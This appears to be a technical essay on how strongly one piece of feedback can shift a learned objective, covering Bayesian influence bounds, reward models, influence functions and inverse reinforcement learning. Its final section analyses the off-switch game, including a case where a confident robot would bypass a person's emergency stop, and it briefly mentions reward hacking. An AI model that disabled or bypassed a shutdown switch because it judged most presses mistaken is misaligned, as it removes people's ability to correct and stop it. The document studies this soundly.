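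In the yes-or-no canteen with an error rate of 1%, the most extreme log-likelihood is ln 0.01, so B is about 4.6 and the limit, exp(4B), is 100 million. This is far above the actual maximum. Replacing one report changes the odds by a factor of at most 99², or 9,801, which happens when the old report favoured one hypothesis by 99 to 1 and the new one favours the other by 99 to 1.

The limit exp(4B) does not depend on n, so it does not shrink as feedback accumulates. No limit that holds for every data set could shrink to nothing, because some data sets leave the objectives tied, like the approvals from diners who had all agreed to give up their plates. Replacing one of those approvals with a clear objection lowers the probability that diners want only speed from 1/2 to 1/100, however many approvals there are.

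Normal errors do not satisfy the theorem's condition if answers can be any size, because the log-likelihood then has no lower limit. Hu, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Guarantees in Posterior Sampling Under Contamination*, show that in the normal model, replacing one item can change the posterior density by an unlimited factor. They propose replacing a small random fraction p of the data with draws from a heavy-tailed distribution g and changing the likelihood from f to (1 − p)f + pg to allow for this. An extreme answer is then unsurprising because it could have come from g. Under mild conditions, as n grows, the chance that two data sets differing in one entry violate any chosen level of privacy shrinks exponentially, and p can fall to zero. This result can improve with n because it covers data sets that the model would typically produce, whereas Wang and colleagues' result covers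 every possible data set, including ties.

Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling*, attribute both privacy and resistance to outliers to smoothness, and call the two properties "deeply linked". If small changes in the data lead to small changes in the posterior, outliers have little effect and an observer can infer little about an individual. They add that an informative prior improves privacy because the posterior then depends less on the data. The same prior also makes it harder for someone's objection to change the posterior.

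### Why an ordinary observation has a 1/n effect

The worst case does not improve with n, but a typical observation in a large data set has a small effect on a Bayesian estimate. Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, show that the influence function of a posterior mean is a covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

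To see where the covariance comes from, give observation i an adjustable weight w, so that its log-likelihood ℓᵢ(m) enters the posterior w times. At w = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. Differentiating the posterior mean of m with respect to w gives

change in the posterior mean per unit of w = Cov(m, ℓᵢ(m))

The covariance is over values of m drawn from the posterior. If observation i tends to be more probable at higher values of m, giving it more weight raises the posterior mean.

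With a lot of data, the posterior in a smooth model covers only a narrow range of m, and within that range each log-likelihood is nearly a straight line. The covariance is then approximately the slope of that line times the variance of m. The slope is the observation's pull and doesn't depend on n. The variance falls as 1/n, because each observation makes the posterior narrower. The product is therefore

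effect of one observation ≈ pull / (n × I)

where I is the average curvature of the log-likelihood per observation. This is the same formula as for the shift of a minimum in ERM, with the pull in place of the tilt g and I in place of μ. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 5, I is 1/25, and a pull of 40 among 100 observations gives 40 / (100/25) = 10 seconds, the same as the shift of the sample mean.

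So ERM and Bayesian updating both give an ordinary item an effect of order 1/n on a quantity that all the data help to determine. This can hold even when the model is wrong. Giordano and Broderick allow the model to omit the true distribution of the data, as long as the posterior narrows around a single value. The approximation doesn't hold for a choice between a few separate hypotheses, as in the canteen's tie.

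It also fails for quantities that only one person's data inform. Suppose the robot learns a separate waiting time for each diner, assuming that preferences vary around a common value with a standard deviation of 5 seconds and that answers have normal errors with the same standard deviation. The diner who entered 1,000 now moves her own waiting time by about 500 seconds, whether the canteen has a hundred diners or a million. Her share was 1/n before because the robot was learning one waiting time for everybody. Giordano and Broderick call quantities like her own waiting time local parameters, and quantities that everyone shares global parameters.

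Developers can use the covariance formula to find out which feedback has the most influence. The posterior is often represented by a few thousand random draws, which are enough to estimate every observation's influence without refitting the model. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) extends the calculation to clusters of related observations, such as all the reports from one diner in a canteen.

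### The price of resisting outliers

If a single true report can change what a learner concludes, so can a false one, because a learner that receives only the number 1,000 must respond the same way whether the diner meant it or mistyped. Errors are common enough to make this a serious problem. Hampel collected estimates of gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points and copying mistakes, from engineering, medicine and seismology, and concluded that data sets normally contain 5–10% wrong values.

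When we estimate the centre of the data, we can protect against such errors with little loss of precision. Hampel reports a calculation by John Tukey in which 10% of the measurements come from a normal distribution three times as wide as the rest. The mean then has an efficiency of about 70%, meaning the best available estimate would need only about 70% as many measurements for the same precision. A 6% trimmed mean has an efficiency above 95% with or without the wide errors.

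Using the median does more harm when the unusual reports are true. If 49 of the 100 diners enter 1,000 and the other 51 enter 0, the median is still 0. Its breakdown point is one half, the highest that a reasonable estimate of a centre can have, so the robot disregards the 49 high reports whether they are false or true. Hampel accepts that robust methods are unsuitable when people really do differ widely, as they do in income, and the quantity of interest is the average over all of them. A developer who wants to reduce the total inconvenience to diners is in a similar position.

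By Wang and colleagues' theorem, a developer can reach a chosen ε below 4B by multiplying every log-likelihood by ε/4B, which amounts to using a generalised posterior with a low η. With B at 4.6 and ε at 1, the objection that multiplied the odds by 99 now multiplies them by only 1.28, and it takes about 18 such objections to do what one did before. The developer also loses precision. In smooth models with much data, the variance of a single draw is 1 + 4B/ε times that of the best estimate, which is about 19 times here, compared with twice without the scaling.

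A learner can also be made too hard to move. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*, study generalised posteriors built from the losses of robust statistics. They prove that one observation has bounded influence on such a posterior only if the slope of the loss is bounded, which matches older results for estimates without a prior. They also define what they believe is the first breakdown point for a posterior. With an uninformative prior and a convex (bowl-shaped) loss whose slope is bounded, the breakdown point is one half, the same as for the median.

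With other priors, the posterior may have no breakdown point. Suppose the errors are Laplace with a scale of 5 seconds, the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and all 100 diners enter a million. Each answer has a pull of 0.2, for a total of 20. The prior's opposing pull at m seconds is m/25, which equals 20 when m is 500. The posterior mean is therefore 500 seconds, even though every diner entered a million. Marusic and colleagues find that losses with a maximum can also leave the posterior with no breakdown point, which they consider undesirable. They recommend robust losses that correspond to a real probability distribution for the data. This requirement is close to the test McAlinn and Takanashi use to distinguish beliefs from mere decision rules.

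Beyond the choice of loss, Hampel recommends setting outliers aside and treating them separately, rather than discarding them before taking a mean, as people habitually do. Hampel also says a program that rejects outliers should report them. In the canteen, the robot could keep its usual wait for now while someone asks the diner whether she really meant 1,000 seconds.

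## One comparison in a language model's reward model

Most feedback on language models consists of comparisons. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to assess a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer praises the plan and another points out the flaw. The chatbot's reward model, the learned reward function that scores its answers, gives the praise a higher score. An annotator then objects to the learned objective by choosing the critical answer.

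A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer at the end that outputs a single number, the score r. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the most common way of fitting it, which uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first answer preferred) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Here m is the reward margin, the first answer's score minus the second's. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that the first answer is preferred, a margin of 1 means 73% and a margin of 5 means 99.3%. The probability depends only on the margin, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the formula goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and is also widely used to rank sports players. A ranking gives each player a separate score, whereas a reward model uses one function to score all answers to all questions,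 so it can also predict preferences between answers that nobody has compared.

### A loss without a limit and a pull with one

The logistic loss of a comparison is −ln σ(m), where m is now the margin of the chosen answer over the rejected one. This is the log loss of the Bradley–Terry model, so minimising its average again maximises the likelihood.

| Margin of the chosen answer | Probability the model gave to that choice | Loss | Pull on the margin |
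|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| −50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 50 | almost exactly 1 |

The loss has no maximum, so the bounded-influence argument does not apply. But the pull, the slope of the loss, is 1 − σ(m), which never exceeds 1. A choice that the reward model had expected hardly pulls at all. One that it had thought very improbable pulls with a force of nearly 1, and a still more improbable one pulls no harder. Laplace errors had a similar effect on the canteen's waiting times. Unlike Student-t errors, the Bradley–Terry model never treats a choice as so strange that it can be ignored. (This limit is for the margin. The effect on the network's weights also depends on how strongly each weight affects the margin.)

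Now compare two candidate reward functions. One predicts a margin of +5 for the critical answer over the praise, and the other predicts −5. When the annotator chooses the critical answer, the likelihood ratio is

σ(5) / σ(−5) = e⁵ ≈ 148

One comparison can therefore overturn odds of 100 to 1. If the two candidates had predicted +0.5 and −0.5, the ratio would have been only 1.6. Diners in the canteen pressed the wrong button at the same rate on every round, but here the assumed error rate depends on the margin and is about 1 in 149 at a margin of 5. The ratio from one comparison is at most eᴹ if no candidate predicts a margin beyond ±M, and it has no upper limit if margins are unlimited.

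### A pair that no other data touch

Suppose 1,000 annotators compare the two answers to the business question, and all of them choose the praise. If nothing else affects this pair, no finite margin is the best fit, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. Then one more annotator chooses the critical answer. The best margin in favour of the praise is now ln(1000/1), or about 6.9, which corresponds to a probability of 1000/1001 that the next annotator will choose the praise. The objection makes the best margin finite, but the reward model still prefers the praise.

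If the objector is the only person who ever compares the two answers, the same arithmetic means that one choice determines the result. The loss keeps falling as the margin between the two answers' scores grows, so the predicted preference for the critical answer approaches certainty.

Developers normally penalise a language model trained on such scores for moving away from its original behaviour. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out that with an infinite margin, the best language model never gives the rejected answer, however heavy the penalty. A small sample can easily create such a margin by accident. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three annotators will unanimously choose it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues were mainly criticising methods that train the language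 model directly on comparisons. They observed that separate reward models largely avoid the problem in practice, because regularisation keeps them from fitting the data fully.

How regularisation limits a lone comparison depends on where the division by n is applied. Suppose a learner adds a penalty of (λ/2)m², with λ = 0.01, to the loss on an isolated pair with margin m. The total is smallest when the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, so σ(−m) = 0.01m. This gives a margin of about 3.4 and a predicted preference of 97%.

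Now suppose the pair is one of 10,000 and the learner adds the same penalty to the average loss. The comparison's pull is a ten-thousandth of what it was, but the penalty's pull is unchanged. The best margin falls to 0.005 and the predicted preference is 50.1%, so averaging leaves the single comparison with almost no effect. This didn't happen in the canteen example because dividing by n scaled everything equally. It doesn't happen with a Bayesian prior either, because averaging divides the prior's penalty by n too.

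Few of the comparisons used to train a real reward model are completely isolated, because comparisons on other questions change the same weights. The effect of any one comparison on the trained model therefore has to be measured.

### Measuring the influence of single comparisons

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used influence functions to estimate how much each comparison affected a reward model's loss on a separate set of trusted comparisons. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 15,000 comparisons from a dataset published by Anthropic. To imitate biased annotators, they had first reversed 6.56% of the labels in one version of the data to favour longer answers, and 4.17% in the other to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or simply agree.

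If influence scores identify bad feedback, the reversed comparisons should score as the most harmful. In a random pair of one reversed and one untouched comparison, the reversed one scored as more harmful 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and other methods based on numerical scores reached about 60%. Min and colleagues then applied their method to the original data. People who checked the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random 100.

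These numbers show that influence scores can find suspicious feedback, but they do not measure how far any one comparison moved the reward model. Measuring that would require retraining the model without each comparison in turn, which takes too much compute at this size, so the size of the approximation error is unknown. The scores also depend on the trusted set. When that set came from a different dataset, the success rate for length bias fell from 80% to 62%. A correct objection to a fault that the trusted annotators had overlooked could also be scored as harmful, since it would conflict with their choices.

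Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested whether removing harmful comparisons improves a reward model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries, removed the 10% with the worst influence scores and retrained it on the rest. Accuracy on 1,000 test comparisons rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. They suspect that the harmful examples are those that go against the consensus in the data, and an isolated objection would also fit that description.

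The effect of removing comparisons can be measured exactly in a much smaller Bradley–Terry model, such as the one behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Users of the Chatbot Arena website compare answers from two language models, and the leaderboard fits one score to each model. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, used influence estimates to search for the votes that mattered most, then removed them and refitted all the scores. Removing two of the 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first.

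Both votes were losses by the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such results were very improbable under the Bradley–Terry model, so each vote had nearly the maximum pull on the fitted scores, while an expected win over the same opponents would have had almost none. The top two models were also so close that a tiny change could reverse their order. Huang and colleagues found that rankings are generally more fragile when scores are close together. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert annotators, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. They were looking for the worst case, and nearly all votes could be removed without consequence. But the two-vote result shows that averaging over tens of thousands of comparisons does not make every one negligible.

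### Posteriors over reward functions

An ordinary reward model is a single best fit, so it doesn't show which other reward functions fit the comparisons almost as well. A learner needs that information to judge how much the next objection should change its estimate. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several methods that add a measure of uncertainty.

The most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to use an ensemble, a group of reward models trained from different random starting points. The ensemble's score is the average of its members' scores, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation. Training whole language models many times takes a lot of compute, so the members often share one language model and differ only in a small network at the end or in a small set of adjustments throughout the model. *RewardUQ* includes both kinds of ensemble and a method that runs one model repeatedly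 with random parts switched off. *RewardUQ* also penalises ensemble members during training for moving far from their starting points, since they might otherwise all become alike.

A cheaper option is the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian (normal) distribution around the best-fitting weights. *RewardUQ* applies it to a reward model that computes a list of features for each answer and scores the answer with a weighted sum of them. The calculation has three steps:

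1. Find the weights θ that minimise the total logistic loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², which represents a Gaussian prior centred on zero.
2. Measure how steeply this total curves at that point. The curvature is H = Σ w·ddᵀ + λI, where d is the difference between the features of the two answers in a comparison, w is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), and I is the identity matrix.
3. Use a Gaussian centred on the best weights, with H⁻¹ as its covariance.

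The number w is 0.25 for a comparison to which the model assigns even odds and 0.007 for one with a margin of 5. Comparisons that the model already predicts confidently therefore narrow the posterior only a little.

*RewardUQ* trained these models on datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Laplace version performed best in most settings but worse than an ensemble on one of the three datasets, and the choice of starting model affected the results more than the choice of method. *RewardUQ* measured the accuracy of the predictions and of the stated confidence, so its results do not show how the posteriors respond to one surprising comparison.

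Developers mostly use these posteriors to penalize uncertainty. They subtract some multiple of it from each reward, so the language model is rewarded less for answers whose high scores rest on little evidence. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also treats the last layer's weights as uncertain, with the related aim of making it harder for a language model to exploit errors in the reward.

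Another use is choosing which comparisons to ask for. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to a final layer of about 512 weights. The system draws a reward function at random from the posterior and picks the answer with the highest reward under that function. It then chooses a second answer to compare with the first, giving weight both to strong candidates and to those whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain. In tests on a two-variable mathematical function, an even mix of the two criteria found the optimum with the fewest comparisons.

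Choosing queries this way can help a future objector because it directs annotators to pairs where the posterior is wide, and one judgment can move a wide posterior furthest. But if the reward model is confidently wrong about the business plan, this method is unlikely to select those two answers for comparison.

### Can a single peak move from one objective to another?

Suppose a learner considers only the two reward functions from the earlier example, with margins of +5 and −5 for the critical answer, and favours the −5 function by 100 to 1. After the annotator chooses the critical answer, the learner instead favours the +5 function by 148 to 100.

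A learner that starts with a Gaussian belief about the margin, with the same mean (−4.9) and standard deviation (0.99), reaches the opposite conclusion after the same comparison. The Gaussian's peak moves only to about −3.9, so the reward model still gives the critical answer only a 2% chance of being preferred. The conclusions differ because the first belief had a small second peak at +5, whereas in the Gaussian belief a margin of +5 is ten standard deviations from the mean and has almost no probability.

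The uncertainty also changes differently. With two reward functions, the standard deviation of the margin rises from 0.99 to 4.9 because the learner is now unsure which is right, whereas the Gaussian narrows slightly. It would narrow considerably more in *RewardUQ*, which leaves out the factor w in its experiments to save computation, so that every comparison adds the full ddᵀ to the curvature. That product is the same whichever answer the annotator chose, so an objection reduces this model's uncertainty by exactly as much as an approval would.

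Like the Laplace approximation, the exact posterior in this model has a single peak, because the curvature H is positive in every direction, whatever the weights. A second peak would require a different prior or a different kind of reward function. The loss of a full neural network can have several separate minima, but a Laplace approximation describes only the region around the minimum that training found.

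A belief with a single peak can still move far if it starts out wide. For one comparison to move the Gaussian belief from a margin of −5 to 0, its initial standard deviation must be about 3.2. A spread that wide is plausible for an unfamiliar kind of question, but not for one already informed by thousands of comparisons.

When the peak does move, its direction determines whether the learner has learned the objection. The change in the weights is roughly H⁻¹d, multiplied by the comparison's pull. The vector d contains every difference between the two answers that the features represent. If the critical answer was also shorter, the comparison raises the weight on brevity as well as the weight on candour. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the change larger for whichever weight earlier comparisons left more uncertain. An annotator who objected to flattery may therefore have taught the reward model mainly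 to prefer short answers. Other comparisons, with long critical answers or short flattering ones, could separate the two preferences.

An ensemble can represent two objectives at once. Suppose nine of ten members give the critical answer a margin of −5 and the tenth gives it +5. If the learner treated the members as hypotheses and multiplied each one's weight by its likelihood, the annotator's choice would shift the odds to 16 to 1 in favour of the tenth. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* weight all members equally, so their average margin would stay at −4 until someone retrained them on data that included the objection. However, reweighting can only promote an objective that some member already has. The members learn from the same comparisons, so a mistake shared by all those comparisons will probably appear in every member.

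Fang and colleagues describe Bradley–Terry mixtures, which contain several sets of scores with a weight for each. Each set can represent a different objective. In the usual form, each comparison may come from a different set, as if different annotators had different tastes. A surprising choice is then evidence that some people want criticism, but most people may still want praise. After many comparisons, one more changes the estimated share of people with each taste only slightly. One objective can replace another only in a model where a single objective explains all the comparisons.

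### Comparisons as demonstrations

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents ICRM, a reward model whose preferences can change without further training. ICRM takes N example comparisons and uses them to judge a new pair of answers. It outputs a belief about z, the probability that people prefer the first answer, as a beta distribution, which is one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

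During training, the first answer is the one that an annotator chose, and the loss for the pair has two parts:

loss = −E[ln z] + λ(N) × KL(belief ‖ prior)

The first part rewards confidence in the annotator's choice. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a prior, multiplied by a number λ(N) that the developers choose. Hong and colleagues prove that for a prior Beta(α₀, β₀), the loss is lowest when the mean of the belief is

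μ* = (α₀ + 1/λ(N)) / (α₀ + β₀ + 1/λ(N))

A uniform prior, which treats every value of z as equally probable, has α₀ = β₀ = 1. With λ(N) = 1, the best mean is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 2/3. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The uniform prior has a density of 1 everywhere, and the likelihood of the annotator's choice is z, so the posterior density is proportional to z. The total probability must equal 1, so the density is 2z. Its mean is the integral of 2z² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3.

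Without a prior, a single comparison of an isolated pair led to a predicted preference of 1. The uniform prior gives probability to all moderate values of z, which makes that comparison far less decisive. The comparison still favours z = 0.99 over z = 0.01 by 99 to 1, the same ratio as the clear objection in the canteen.

The value 2/3 minimises the loss for one pair, assuming the model can choose its output for that pair freely. It is not a measured effect, and a neural network with shared weights need not reach it. In practice, the developers also set λ to 0.1 in λ(N) = λ/N, which moves the optimum to 11/12 with one demonstration and 641/642 with 64. Since 1/λ(N) has the same role as η in a generalised posterior, the annotator's choice with one demonstration counts as much as ten independent choices would under Bayes' rule.

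Hong and colleagues tested ICRM on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons about chat, safety, code and mathematics. It chose the right answer 60.5% of the time with one demonstration and 70.8% with 64. The second demonstration added 4.4 points, and the last 32 together added 1.7. The standard deviation over four runs fell from 3.5 to 1.0 points, so the result also depended less on which demonstrations it received. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with no demonstrations scored 70.2%, so ICRM's main advantage is that people can steer it. When the demonstrations favoured harmful or dishonest answers, it followed them on up to 89% of new pairs. With eight pairs of right and wrong solutions as demonstrations, it also served as a reward for training a small language model in mathematics.

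Another test reversed a fraction of the demonstrations and checked how often ICRM followed the reversed preference on new pairs. The developers' ideal was an equal fraction, for example 25% of new pairs when 25% of the demonstrations were reversed. With 64 demonstrations, ICRM differed from this ideal by 7.6 percentage points on average. In a related test with 32 demonstrations, removing the penalty for leaving the prior raised the average error from 10 points to 25. The ideal is a sensible target for representing a divided group of people, but it means that one contrary demonstration among 64 should change about one judgement in 64. A lone objector would then have the same 1/n share of influence that Bayesian updating seemed to avoid.

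*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) analyses a simplified network with this share built in. The network multiplies each demonstration's label by the demonstration's similarity to the new pair, averages the results and applies the function σ to the average. A surprising label counts no more than an expected one, and no later step multiplies the average by N. Averaging therefore limits the effect of a single demonstration here, although it did not limit the effect of a single button press in the canteen.

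Sun and colleagues prove that for some people's preferences, this network keeps making wrong predictions even with unlimited demonstrations. They attribute the failure to yes-or-no comparisons carrying too little information, and add each person's decision time as a further signal. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward function fitted to one person's comparisons approaches the right probabilities as the data grow. The comparisons contain enough information, and the network loses it by applying the same fixed linear rule to everyone's average.

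## One press of the off switch

A robot is carrying a tray of glasses across a canteen when a woman presses its emergency stop. The press halts the robot whatever its learned objective is. It is also evidence of what she wants, because people press the switch more often when a robot is about to do harm than when it is about to do something useful. How far one press should change the learned objective depends on how much more often people press it in the first case than in the second.

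### Actions as evidence about goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what a person does. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior over reward functions and treat each action by an expert as evidence. They keep a whole distribution because a few actions usually fit several very different reward functions. The likelihood of an action a in a situation s is

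P(a | s, reward function) ∝ exp(α × Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect after taking action a and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The number α expresses confidence in the expert's skill. Most later work calls it β and describes the expert as noisily rational, meaning she is more likely to choose better options but doesn't always choose the best one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same likelihood in the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels.

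*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the idea to almost any kind of feedback. The learner needs to know which options the person had and which robot behaviour each option stands for, because a reward function scores paths and can't directly score a button press. In a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown. Even shoes lined up at an entrance are evidence, since someone could have left them in a heap.

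A person at an off switch can press it or do nothing. If she does nothing, the robot carries out its plan. If she presses, it stays where it is for the rest of the time. Her press is therefore a comparison between stopping and the plan, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies with β added:

P(press) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × d))

where d is the reward of the plan minus the reward of stopping. At β = 0 she presses at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes.

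Jeon and colleagues also offer a reason for the exponential form. Suppose we know only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best available reward. Of all the distributions that fit this average, the exponential one assumes the least else. A larger shortfall means a lower β. This justifies the formula as a default, but it is not evidence that people make mistakes in this pattern.

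### The ceiling on one choice

If all rewards lie within a range of width R, then d lies between −R and R. A press is most probable when d is −R and least probable when d is R, so the largest likelihood ratio that one press can have is

[1 + exp(βR)] / [1 + exp(−βR)] = exp(βR)

This is the earlier ceiling for comparisons, eᴹ, where the largest margin M is now βR. It depends only on the product of β and R, so doubling every reward and halving β changes nothing. A value of β therefore means little unless we know the scale of the rewards. Two independent presses can reach exp(2βR).

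Choices among more options have a higher ceiling. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, model an emergency stop as a choice of when to stop, made by someone who can see the robot's planned path. With k possible moments, the ceiling becomes

[1 + (k − 1) × exp(βR)] / [1 + (k − 1) × exp(−βR)]

For βR = 3, this is 20 with two options and 126 with ten, and it approaches exp(2βR), or 403, as the number of options k grows. The timing of the stop also helps the learner find out what was wrong. For example, a stop at step 6 suggests that the next steps would have lowered the total reward.

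The ceiling can also be high because an action has long-lasting effects. If each step in Ramachandran and Amir's model has a reward between −1 and 1, and each later step counts 90% as much as the step before, the values of two actions can differ by up to 18. Even with β at 0.5, a choice between them can have a likelihood ratio of about 8,000.

As β grows without limit, the ceiling does too, and each choice becomes a constraint. A press then means that stopping is at least as good as the plan, which eliminates every reward function that ranks the plan higher. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses the same limit to treat a demonstration as preferred to every alternative. One demonstration can refute a supposed strict rule in the same way.

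In a case study with a robot arm, Jeon and colleagues show how quickly constraints can rule out reward functions. They began with 1,371 ways of weighting efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table. A designer's rough reward function, one improved path and one comparison left only weightings that produced the right motion in both training layouts and both test layouts. But every piece of feedback was consistent with the true weights, and with constraints, a single mistaken piece can permanently eliminate the true reward function.

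### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that can prevent the press. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can propose the action and wait, act at once in a way that bypasses the switch, or switch itself off. Both want the outcome that is best for her, and the payoffs are:

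| Robot's move | If she presses | If she does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A perfectly rational person presses the off switch only if U is negative. By Theorem 1 of the paper, waiting for such a person is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Suppose the robot thinks U is +1 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9, because the person will block the action if U is −1.

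Her press is also a decisive observation. A perfectly rational person never stops a good action, so after the press the robot's probability that the action was good falls to zero, whether it started at 90% or 99.9999%. The only exception is a robot that was completely certain the action was good, which can't learn from her press because it has no hypothesis that could explain it.

If the person is noisily rational, one press provides only limited evidence. With β = 3 and an action worth either +1 or −1, she presses with probability 95.3% if the action is bad and 4.7% if it is good, so the likelihood ratio is exp(3), or about 20. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use β for a temperature, the inverse of the β used here, so their perfectly rational person has a β of 0.) The exponent is 3 rather than 6 because stopping is always worth 0, so the values of acting and stopping never differ by more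 than 1. After the press, a robot that favoured "good" by 9 to 1 favours "bad" by 2.2 to 1, but one that started at 99 to 1 still favours "good" by about 5 to 1.

The strength of a press matters even before anyone presses. Waiting and acting at once have different results only if she presses, so

value of waiting − value of acting at once = −P(press) × (expected U after a press)

The robot therefore gains by leaving the switch working exactly when a press would convince it that the action is harmful on average. At prior odds of 9 to 1, waiting is worth 0.85 and acting at once 0.80. At 99 to 1, waiting is worth 0.94 and acting at once 0.98. A robot that maximises expected reward would then bypass the switch, because it expects most presses to be mistakes.

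For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the advantage of waiting into two terms:

advantage = (variance of the belief) × (average slope) − |mean of the belief| × P(correction)

A correction is a response that overrules the robot's best guess. The slope measures how quickly the chance that the human allows the action rises with U. The first term is the value of what the robot can learn from a human press, which is zero if the robot has no uncertainty. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the presses were as random as lightning strikes, which have a likelihood ratio of 1 because they are equally probable whether the action is good or bad.

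In this game the press is the robot's only source of information about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an earlier stage in which the person sends the robot some of her preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot learns her utility function from these messages, then decides whether to defer to her about a new option. If she is perfectly rational, each message rules out every utility function inconsistent with it. If she makes random errors, the messages only change the probabilities of the utility functions.

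Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusions as the analysis of the original game. An uncertain robot should always defer to a perfectly rational person. If the person makes errors, a robot that is certain about her utility should never defer, and an uncertain one should defer only in some cases. They then ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. Robots that kept a posterior over utility functions sometimes deferred, but those that kept only a single best estimate never did. In this setting, an ordinary reward model would therefore give the robot no reason to wait for an objection, although retraining on the objection might still change the estimate.

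### Who pressed, and what was at stake

Some presses should carry little weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the goal is clear and the toddler can't judge whether the car is driving well. Suppose the car starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of continuing, with the same values of +1 and −1 as before. If the toddler has a β of 0.1, a press lowers the odds only to about 905 to 1. A press by an adult with a β of 3 lowers them to about 50 to 1.

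The toddler's low β represents a limited understanding of driving, not a lower status. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. But a developer who sets β for a group of people decides how much their objections can count, and if the value is unfairly low, those people would find it hard to correct by objecting.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object that noise of the exponential form is often unnatural. They allow any probability of a mistake, which may differ between good and bad actions. The likelihood ratio of a press is then the probability of pressing when the action is bad divided by the probability of pressing when it is good. If people miss half of all bad actions but press during only one good action in 1,000, the ratio is still 500. A press therefore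 remains strong evidence even if people often fail to press, as long as false alarms are rare.

The form of the noise also determines whether the stakes matter. The table compares three noise models, each chosen to give a ratio of about 20 when the action is worth +1 under one hypothesis and −1 under the other. Benavoli and colleagues use the normal noise model.

| Value of the action under the two hypotheses | Fixed error rate of 4.7% | Noisily rational, β = 3 | Normal noise |
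|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 or −0.1 | 20 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| +1 or −1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| +2 or −2 | 20 | 403 | about 2,400 |
| +3 or −3 | 20 | about 8,100 | about 3.7 million |

With a fixed error rate, a press to save a spoon is as strong evidence as a press to save a life. The other two models assume that people rarely make mistakes when much is at stake, which is plausible for someone with time to think but less so for someone who panics. Data on small decisions would barely distinguish the last two columns, although they differ by a factor of more than 400 in the bottom row.

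Even a strong press gives little information about how bad the plan was. Jeon and colleagues write that a robot switched off in a panic should infer that its plan had a "tragically low reward". In their two-option model with β = 3, however, the probability of a press is 95.3% if the plan is a nuisance worth −1 and nearly 100% if it is a catastrophe worth −100, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.05. They suggest that the person's choice to use the off switch, when she could have corrected the robot or spoken to it, is further evidence. If people keep the switch for emergencies, that choice can reveal more than the press alone.

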